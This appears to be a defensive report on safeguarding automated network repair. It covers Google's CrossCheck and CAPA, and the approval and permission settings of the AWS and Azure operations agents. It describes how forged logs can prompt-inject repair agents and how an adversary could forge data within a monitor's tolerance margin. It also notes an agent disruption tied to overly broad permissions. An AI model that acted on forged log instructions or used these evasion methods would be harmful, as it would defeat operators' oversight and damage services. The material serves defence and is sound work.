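|---|---|---|---|
| A's data centre to A | 71 | 70 | 40 |
| A to B | 71 | 70 | 40 |
| B's data centre to B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B to B's data centre | 40 | 40 | 40 |
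| B to C | 81 | 80 | 50 |
| C to C's data centre | 81 | 80 | 50 |

All six links agree to within 2 per cent when the table is correct, but only two of the six (33 per cent) agree when it is faulty, and CrossCheck raises a warning.

The topology test is simpler. Each link has five indicators: physical status at each end, heartbeat status at each end, and whether the repaired load is above zero. CrossCheck treats the link as working if most of them indicate that it is, then compares that result with the controller's map.

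The operator chooses what happens after a warning. In their 2024 paper, Krentsel and colleagues suggested that the system could alert an engineer or temporarily revert to the last accepted input. Reverting is faster, but if the warning is false, the controller works from old information while the network changes.

In that paper, Krentsel and colleagues also considered testing whether a router's "drain" status, which tells the controller to avoid the router, is correct. This is harder because operators often drain a working router before maintenance. The router can still carry traffic, so a measurement can't show whether the drain is a mistake. They suggested attaching to each drain a reason that software could check.

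### Four weeks on Google's network

Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks as a shadow system, which reads live data but doesn't affect the network. They first had to make two corrections. Some routers count packet headers but the demand table doesn't, which made the predicted loads about 2 per cent too low. The routers also counted traffic that came up from a data centre and went straight back down without crossing the network.

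In the four weeks, CrossCheck raised no false alarms. It also detected the one incorrect input known to have occurred. A new software release had double-counted the demand in a copy of the database. The existing checks missed the error, and the figures stayed wrong for most of three days before someone noticed. The live controller used a different copy and was unaffected, but some capacity-planning systems used the false figures.

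The incident shows that CrossCheck can find a real error in live data, in this case long before people did. One incident is very weak evidence of how often CrossCheck would succeed, since a system that catches half of all such errors would have an even chance of catching a single one. The error was also easy to detect, because doubling every demand produces a large disagreement on almost every link that carries traffic. Any error that nobody noticed would be missing from the results.

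The record on false alarms is stronger, but it covers only four weeks. A system that averaged about three false alarms every four weeks, occurring at random, would still have a 5 per cent chance of producing none in that period. Operators could tolerate three false alarms every four weeks, which is far fewer than Pathak and colleagues' detector for Blink would produce on a large network.

Krentsel and colleagues also ran CrossCheck on older data from an outage in which an incorrect input had taken all of a router's healthy links out of use. CrossCheck correctly identified the links as working. This is a second real case, though the researchers already knew what the error was.

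### Simulated errors

To test a wider range of errors, Krentsel and colleagues altered recorded data from Google's network and two smaller research networks, Abilene and GÉANT. When they removed traffic from the demand table in Google's data, CrossCheck detected 74 per cent of errors that affected 2 to 3 per cent of total demand, and every error that affected 5 per cent or more. Results were only slightly worse when they increased some demands and reduced others, so CrossCheck does not check only total demand.

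They then corrupted the routers' measurements and left the demand correct, to see when CrossCheck would raise false alarms. It raised none until more than 30 per cent of the counters read zero. It was more sensitive to missing forwarding tables, and false alarms began once more than 4 per cent of routers failed to report theirs. Much of this resilience comes from the repair step. When 30 per cent of GÉANT's counters were wrong, CrossCheck raised a false alarm in under 2 per cent of cases with repair and over 90 per cent without it.

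The method should also work better on larger networks. Let $p$ be the chance that a link agrees when the demand is correct, and $n$ the number of links. If the links deviate independently,

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le e^{-nD}, \qquad D = \Gamma \ln\frac{\Gamma}{p} + (1-\Gamma)\ln\frac{1-\Gamma}{1-p}.$$

With 1,000 links, $p = 0.75$ and Google's value of $\Gamma$, the theorem's upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3.5 per cent per check. The real rate may be much lower, but a rate near this limit would produce several false alarms a day. The four weeks of live data are therefore better evidence that false alarms are rare than the theorem is.

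### An adversary who knows the rule

Krentsel and colleagues designed CrossCheck to catch bugs and tested it on random errors, but it would still make some forgeries harder. In the invented network, an adversary who deletes the A-to-C traffic from the demand table would also have to alter measurements for four links, across all three routers, to hide the deletion completely. An attacker who has broken into the system that measures demand may have no access to the routers.

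A more careful adversary might be able to evade CrossCheck by falsifying only the demand table, without tampering with the routers. Normally, about 75 per cent of Google's links agree with the table, and CrossCheck raises a warning when agreement falls to 71.4 per cent. That leaves a margin of 3.6 points, or about 36 links in a network of 1,000. Krentsel and colleagues roughly estimate that one entry in a demand table affects about 40 counters, which is around 20 links. An adversary could therefore falsify one entry by any amount and often stay within the margin, because the rule counts only how many links disagree, not by how much. The controller might then leave too little capacity between two cities. The simulations don't cover this case, since each one altered at least 5 per cent of the entries.

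The demand table also supplies a vote in the repair step. This helps with bugs, because the demand comes from a different source and can outvote faulty counters. But if the demand is forged, the adversary already controls one vote in five. Connections at the edge of the network have only three votes, so the forged demand and one matching forged counter would form a majority.

Research on control systems has found similar limits. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the example of three sensors measuring the same thing, one of which an adversary controls. Without noise, the two good sensors would match exactly and expose the third. With noise, all three differ slightly, so the adversary can falsify its reading by a small amount without being detected. This weakens the defence, but it is still possible to find two sensors that give a usable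 estimate.

Voting fails if the adversary controls enough of the sensors. *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (2019) restates the known result that a correct estimate is impossible once half or more of the sensors are under attack. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes methods that can work beyond this limit, but only under particular conditions.

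### When the sources share an origin

CrossCheck's voting works best when its sources fail independently. In five years of major outages, Krentsel and colleagues found no case where bugs affected more than one of the three kinds of router measurement at once. This is good evidence that accidental faults rarely coincide, but an adversary would try to corrupt several sources at once, and an intruder who controls a router can falsify its link status, counters and forwarding table together.

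An intruder who controls the router at one end of a link controls two of that link's five topology votes. An intruder who controls the routers at both ends has four, enough to make a working link seem broken. Such an intruder could simply drop the traffic, but false reports might also make the central controller rearrange paths elsewhere in the network.

In the simulations, counters that all read zero were harder to repair than counters with random errors, because zeros at opposite ends of a link match. In their 2024 paper, Krentsel and colleagues suggested that a bug in one manufacturer's software could make many routers report the same wrong value. Operators reduce this risk by buying from several manufacturers and installing updates in stages. Those precautions would also slow an adversary who had found a weakness in one manufacturer's routers, but they wouldn't help if the adversary could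 alter the database where CrossCheck collects all its measurements.

Conservation of flow has failed as a security check before. WATCHERS, an earlier method for finding routers that secretly discard packets, compared the traffic entering and leaving them. *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols* (Hughes, Aura and Bishop, 2000) showed that an adversary could defeat WATCHERS because it did not properly verify the assumptions behind this comparison. The paper proposed improvements and did not reject the principle.

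Power grids are a closer parallel to CrossCheck. Their operators combine many meter readings to estimate the state of the grid and use disagreements among the readings to find bad ones. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed in simulations that an adversary who knew the grid's configuration and could alter the right meters could change the estimate undetected, because the false readings agree with one another. In the invented network, the equivalent would be to add 30 gigabits of imaginary A-to-C traffic to the demand table and to every counter along the route, so that all the sums still balance. Liu and colleagues also found that an adversary could do more damage by exploiting the measurement errors that operators normally tolerate. They acknowledged practical constraints on such attacks, which require a lot of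 knowledge and access.

An outsider can create a real symptom, as in the attack on Blink. If hijacked computers flood a network with traffic, the demand table and the routers' counters will both record it correctly, and CrossCheck should accept the input. Cross-checking can confirm that the traffic exists, but the system must still determine its cause.

For AIOps agents, Bilal and colleagues suggest comparing metrics, traces and logs, and treating a disagreement as a reason to seek more confirmation or give the agent less freedom to act. This could expose an intruder who has altered only the logs. It would help less against AIOpsDoom, whose failed requests can show up in all three and so seem to support the planted diagnosis. The deployment history would be a better source to check against, because a website visitor can't write to it.

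## Limits on what automated repair may do alone

Even good cross-checking will sometimes accept a false signal. Other safeguards limit what the automation can do next, so that a forgery causes a small or temporary loss instead of an outage. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on such limits and describes how Google regulates changes to the networks inside its data centres. Google built CAPA to contain mistakes by its own staff and software, but a limit on harmful changes works the same way whether the cause is a bug or an attacker.

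### What each limit prevents and costs

| Limit | Harm it contains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the agent's job, such as changing DNS records while investigating a slow page | Someone must keep the permissions up to date and carry out any repair they leave out |
| Approval enforced outside the model | A harmful repair that a well-informed reviewer would reject | Each repair waits for a person, even at night |
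| Cap on simultaneous changes | One false signal that takes everything down at once | Slow repair of a real fault that affects many machines |
| Staged changes | Harm that becomes visible in an early stage | A wait between stages |
| Tested rollback | Lasting harm from a change that is reversible | Regular practice, and storage for old versions |
| A way to suspend automation | A loop that keeps repeating a harmful repair | Engineers do the repairs by hand in the meantime |

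Permissions are the simplest of these limits to enforce, but they are easy to get wrong. In December 2025, a disruption involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro affected AWS Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. The Financial Times blamed the AI, while Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. According to The Stack, Amazon said an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that it now requires peer review for access to live systems. Whichever account is right, a narrower role would probably have prevented the disruption.

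Approval only works as a limit if software outside the model enforces it. If the requirement to ask before changing DNS records is only a rule in the prompt, compliance depends on the same model that has just read the forged log. In *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026), Steve Wilson, who co-leads a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications, calls such rules "suggestions to the model, not enforceable security controls".

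Staging and rollback depend on someone noticing the harm. An adversary who can forge the health check can make every stage look successful. Rollback also can't undo the theft of a password or restore deleted data that nobody backed up. A way to suspend automation is useful when the automation is causing the damage. Amazon's engineers did this during the October 2025 outage by switching off automatic failover.

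### A fault report on a hundred servers

Suppose a company has 100 servers, and a forged signal reports a fault on all of them. The automation may remove at most ten before a person decides about the rest. The person needs 15 minutes to decide, and restoring wrongly removed servers takes an hour.

Without the cap, the automation removes all 100 servers and the company has no service for an hour, a loss of 6,000 server-minutes. With the cap, the automation removes only ten servers, a loss of 600 server-minutes, and customers may notice nothing if the other 90 can carry the traffic.

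If all 100 faults are real and a healthy replacement is ready for each server, the automation would replace them all at once without the cap. The cap keeps 90 faulty servers running for 15 minutes, which adds up to 1,350 server-minutes of bad service.

Let $q$ be the probability that a report like this is false. If a minute of bad service from one server does as much harm as a minute without that server, the cap is worthwhile when

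$$5{,}400\,q > 1{,}350\,(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 20 per cent. If the faulty servers are leaking customer data, a minute of running them might be ten times as harmful as a minute without them. Then the cap is worthwhile only if $q$ is above about 71 per cent.

The assumption that replacement servers are available favours automation. If the company has no spares, removing all 100 servers leaves it with no service even when the faults are real, so the cap does much less harm and may even help. When 100 servers break at the same moment, a shared cause such as a bad release is also more likely than independent faults, and the right repair is then to undo the release.

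Google's routing software similarly stops changing routes when a large number of switches stop responding, because the switches may still be forwarding traffic and have only lost contact with the software. Liu and colleagues also describe an outage in which this rule made recovery harder because the switches really were unhealthy, and engineers had to find an emergency override to restart them.

How well a cap limits an adversary depends on its details. If the limit resets every hour, ten forged reports an hour will empty the company's racks in ten hours. If it applies only to the total, the adversary can choose the ten servers that handle payments, so each important group needs its own limit. Forged faults can also use up the allowance and delay the repair of real ones. And if the person who reviews the case accepts the forgery and releases the other 90 servers, the cap will only have delayed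 the attack by 15 minutes.

### The rules in CAPA

Google introduced CAPA ("containment and prevention architecture") because at least 58 per cent of outages in its data-centre networks since 2018 had resulted from its own management work, such as upgrades, repairs and expansions. Engineers already knew how to do this work safely, but dozens of teams had to remember to do so every time.

Under CAPA, only a small set of central services can change the network. The programs that plan changes send requests to these services, which check every request against the rules.

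The main rule is to drain equipment before changing it, which means moving its traffic elsewhere. If the change breaks the equipment, few users are affected. The central services reject changes to equipment that should have been drained but has not been.

A drain needs enough spare capacity. Google divides most parts of these networks into four sections that it can operate separately, and any three can carry the normal load. A program has to wait to drain a section if another is already out of service, whether for planned work or because it has failed.

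Other limits cap how many changes run at once, at scales from a single block of switches to the whole world. For example, a policy might require a 15-minute wait between changing one of the four sections that connect a data centre to the outside and changing the next. This puts at most a quarter of that capacity at risk in any 15 minutes, but changing all four sections takes at least 45 minutes.

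The services check the network's health before and during each drain. If a check fails partway through a drain, they can reverse it automatically. When Liu and colleagues described the system, the services could not yet reverse a completed drain or the changes that followed it.

Google reached this arrangement gradually. Staff originally ran scripts by hand. The company moved the scripts' functions into shared services, restricted who could use them, and then added CAPA's features over several years, some of them in response to a large outage in 2019. Engineering and operations staff agree on the limits, and after an outage, engineers have to recreate the conditions in an automated test to confirm that any new protection works.

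### Fewer and shorter outages

Liu and colleagues counted incidents in which a management change caused a network to lose at least 5 per cent of test packets for at least five minutes. The figures below are adjusted for the growth of Google's networks and scaled so that 2018 equals 1.

| Year | Incidents | Total duration |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2019 | 2.36 | 5.96 |
| 2020 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
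| 2021 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 2022 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

From 2018 to 2022, incidents fell by 73 per cent and their total duration by 82 per cent. Google could not run a controlled experiment because customers would not accept being in the unprotected group. Liu and colleagues credit most of the improvement to CAPA because it was the company's main investment in reliability in those years. That is reasonable, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A single outage in 2019 accounts for 73 per cent of the total duration across the five years, so a few years without such an event could be partly luck. The drop in the number of incidents is more convincing because it lasted for three years.

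Google's engineers also reviewed the outages one by one and judged that CAPA had, or could have, prevented or reduced 84 per cent of them. They were assessing their own system with hindsight, so this figure may be generous.

One incident shows how CAPA handles a false signal. Google keeps a model of how its networks should be configured, and automation corrects any difference between the model and the real network. A bug altered the model for every data centre, so the automation requested a huge number of changes that would have reconfigured all the switches. CAPA let only a few through, after draining the equipment, and warned staff about the unusual backlog. An intruder who corrupted the model would presumably have met the same limits.

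In another incident, a faulty program tried to retire switches across several blocks of a data centre instead of one. CAPA rejected the request because some of those switches were still carrying traffic. The rejection was also a form of cross-checking, since the live traffic contradicted the claim that the switches were ready for removal.

### Exceptions and failures

Google's CAPA doesn't require a drain for most changes to a single rack's switch, because these can affect only a handful of machines. Many racks have only one switch, so draining it would mean moving all the work off the servers connected to it.

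CAPA also does not restrict automatic rerouting. Liu and colleagues considered slowing it down after several incidents in which bad routing updates spread quickly, but decided that a fast response to broken links was worth the risk. They also exclude deliberate attacks by users, such as traffic floods. CAPA would therefore do little against an attack like the one on Blink, in which false retransmissions trigger rerouting.

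Some failures got past the rules, or would have. In an outage before CAPA required the relevant drain, automation mistakenly removed many working rack switches. The programs that test for packet loss ran on servers below those switches, and the monitoring system had shut them down too, so it detected no loss. Checking that traffic had left the switches would have helped, but making the change in stages would not, because each stage would have looked healthy.

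A different fault spread through part of the network without visible harm until it had reached enough sections to cause congestion. CAPA monitored spare capacity but miscalculated it for links of different speeds. Another time, technicians unplugged cables that were carrying traffic, which software cannot prevent.

The rules also cause delays and cost money. A program can wait indefinitely for permission and hold up others until a person intervenes. Google has to buy spare capacity. It uses some of this for low-priority traffic, but a few customers complain when maintenance displaces that traffic. Google also keeps emergency tools for large outages that could disable the central services, and has to test them regularly because people rarely use them.

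CAPA is evidence about ordinary automation, which submits changes in fixed formats. Bilal and colleagues warn against treating a principle borrowed from elsewhere as validated for language-model agents that can make changes. The central services should be just as able to reject an agent's request, but an agent can also cause harm that a drain can't contain, such as by leaking a password.

### What two commercial agents may do

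On 25 August 2026, AWS gave its agent the ability to change customers' resources (*What's new*, 2026). Before that, the agent could do little more than investigate and open tickets, and AWS listed this restriction first among its safeguards against prompt injection. Customers who turn on the new ability lose that protection and rely on approval and permissions instead.

Microsoft's agent has different defaults. The table compares the AWS settings of early December 2026 with the Azure settings of June 2026, which come from Microsoft's *Run modes*.

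| Setting | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Power to make changes | Off until the customer enables it | Depends on the permissions the customer grants |
| Approval | Needed for every change | Needed in Review mode, not in Autonomous mode |
| Default for incidents | Asks first | Acts alone |
| Range of changes | A list that AWS maintains | Any Azure command within the agent's permissions |

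Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, explains how AWS limits what its agent can do. The customer gives the agent a role that sets the maximum permissions it can receive. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation. The agent will not delete resources or loosen certain limits on its own permissions, even if the operator approves. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent's run pauses until the service receives the decision, which suggests that the model cannot approve its own request.

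The ceiling in AWS's ready-made policy permits almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials, so safety depends mainly on the later steps. Those steps also block useful repairs. In Takayama's first test, the agent found that a database had lost a firewall rule but could not restore the rule because that operation was not on AWS's list. In the second, it repaired a network route after Takayama pressed the approval button.

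AWS has since added a way to run a repair plan one stage at a time. Its *Document history* (2026) lists new guidance, dated 2 December, on doing this and on stopping a plan and rolling it back.

Azure's settings are easier to misread. The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so a customer who wants to follow that advice has to change the setting on each plan that handles them. Even in Review mode, the approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails or query outside services without approval unless the customer adds separate controls.

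Permissions still apply in Autonomous mode. Microsoft says an agent with read-only access has to ask an administrator to authorise a repair, and does not keep the extra permissions afterwards. Customers who want fast unattended repair will naturally grant wider access in advance, which removes this check.

Microsoft suggests starting in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the patterns that staff consistently approve. That is a sensible way to find routine work, but a record of approving restarts for genuine faults doesn't show that staff would approve a restart prompted by a forged one. An adversary who knows which repairs are routine has a good reason to forge the faults that trigger them.

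### Binding rules and advice

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The people overseeing these systems must be able to interrupt them and must be aware that they may rely on them too much. The high-risk class includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, so it may cover some network automation, but probably not an agent that restarts an online shop's servers.

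Advice on agents is often stricter but has no legal force. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists "excessive agency" among its top ten risks for language-model applications. The term covers agents with more power or freedom than their work needs. Churchill reports that the risk rose from sixth place to third in 2026.

*'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), from the security advisory company IANS, recommends that any agent that reads logs or alerts be read-only and have no access to DNS, identity systems, deployment pipelines or production. This would have stopped Tenet's DNS demonstration. But it would rule out nearly all automated repair by such agents, since a repair agent has to read alerts and change live systems. A company that wants both this protection and automated repair has to put a separate program or a person between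 the diagnosis and the change.

AWS's security documentation makes customers responsible for connecting only data sources that are unlikely to contain prompt injections, but few companies could promise that about a public website's logs.

### When to wait for a person

Some repairs can't wait for a person to approve them. A data-centre network at Google needs a hardware repair about every 35 minutes on average, and Google runs many such networks. Reviewing every repair by hand would require a large staff, who would spend most of their time approving harmless requests.

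Liu and colleagues argue that a network with a 99.9 per cent availability target will almost certainly miss it after any failure that needs human intervention. They give the permitted downtime as about four minutes a month, but 0.1 per cent of a month is about 43 minutes. That is enough time for a quick human decision on a rare fault, but not for several. The argument is much stronger for rerouting, where even a short wait means lost packets.

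An agent can help resolve incidents faster without permission to carry out repairs. Amazon's advertising business reported that AWS's agent cut investigation time by 58 per cent across nine teams in April and May 2026, and that the average time to resolve an incident improved by 33 per cent. The agent could not change resources at that point. These are early results from the company that sells the agent, but they suggest that a good part of the benefit comes from faster diagnosis.

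Human approval can also fail, because people tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Psychologists call this "automation bias" and have observed it in trained professionals such as airline pilots. It is likely to help a forged diagnosis get approved, especially when the agent has added true details about the system. Nobody appears to have measured how often working engineers approve repairs based on forged diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the 15 minutes in the hundred-server example would lead to a careful check or only delay the repair.

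AWS is trying to replace some approvals with proofs. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users think waiting for human approval defeats the purpose of automation. AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December, turns a customer's rules into a form that software can check mathematically, to prove that an agent will always stay within them. This could make caps and permissions more dependable. But a proof that the agent restarts only servers with a reported fault does not show that the report is true. If the rule sets no limit on the number of restarts, an agent could obey it and still restart all 100 servers on a forged signal.

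People's time is better spent on changes that are hard to undo or that affect many users. Churchill would let an agent restart a named service under fixed conditions, but would require a person to approve changes to DNS, access rights or production traffic. Before approving such a change, the reviewer can often test the reported fault directly. In the hundred-server example, testing three of the 90 servers still running would take a minute or two and would probably expose the forgery.
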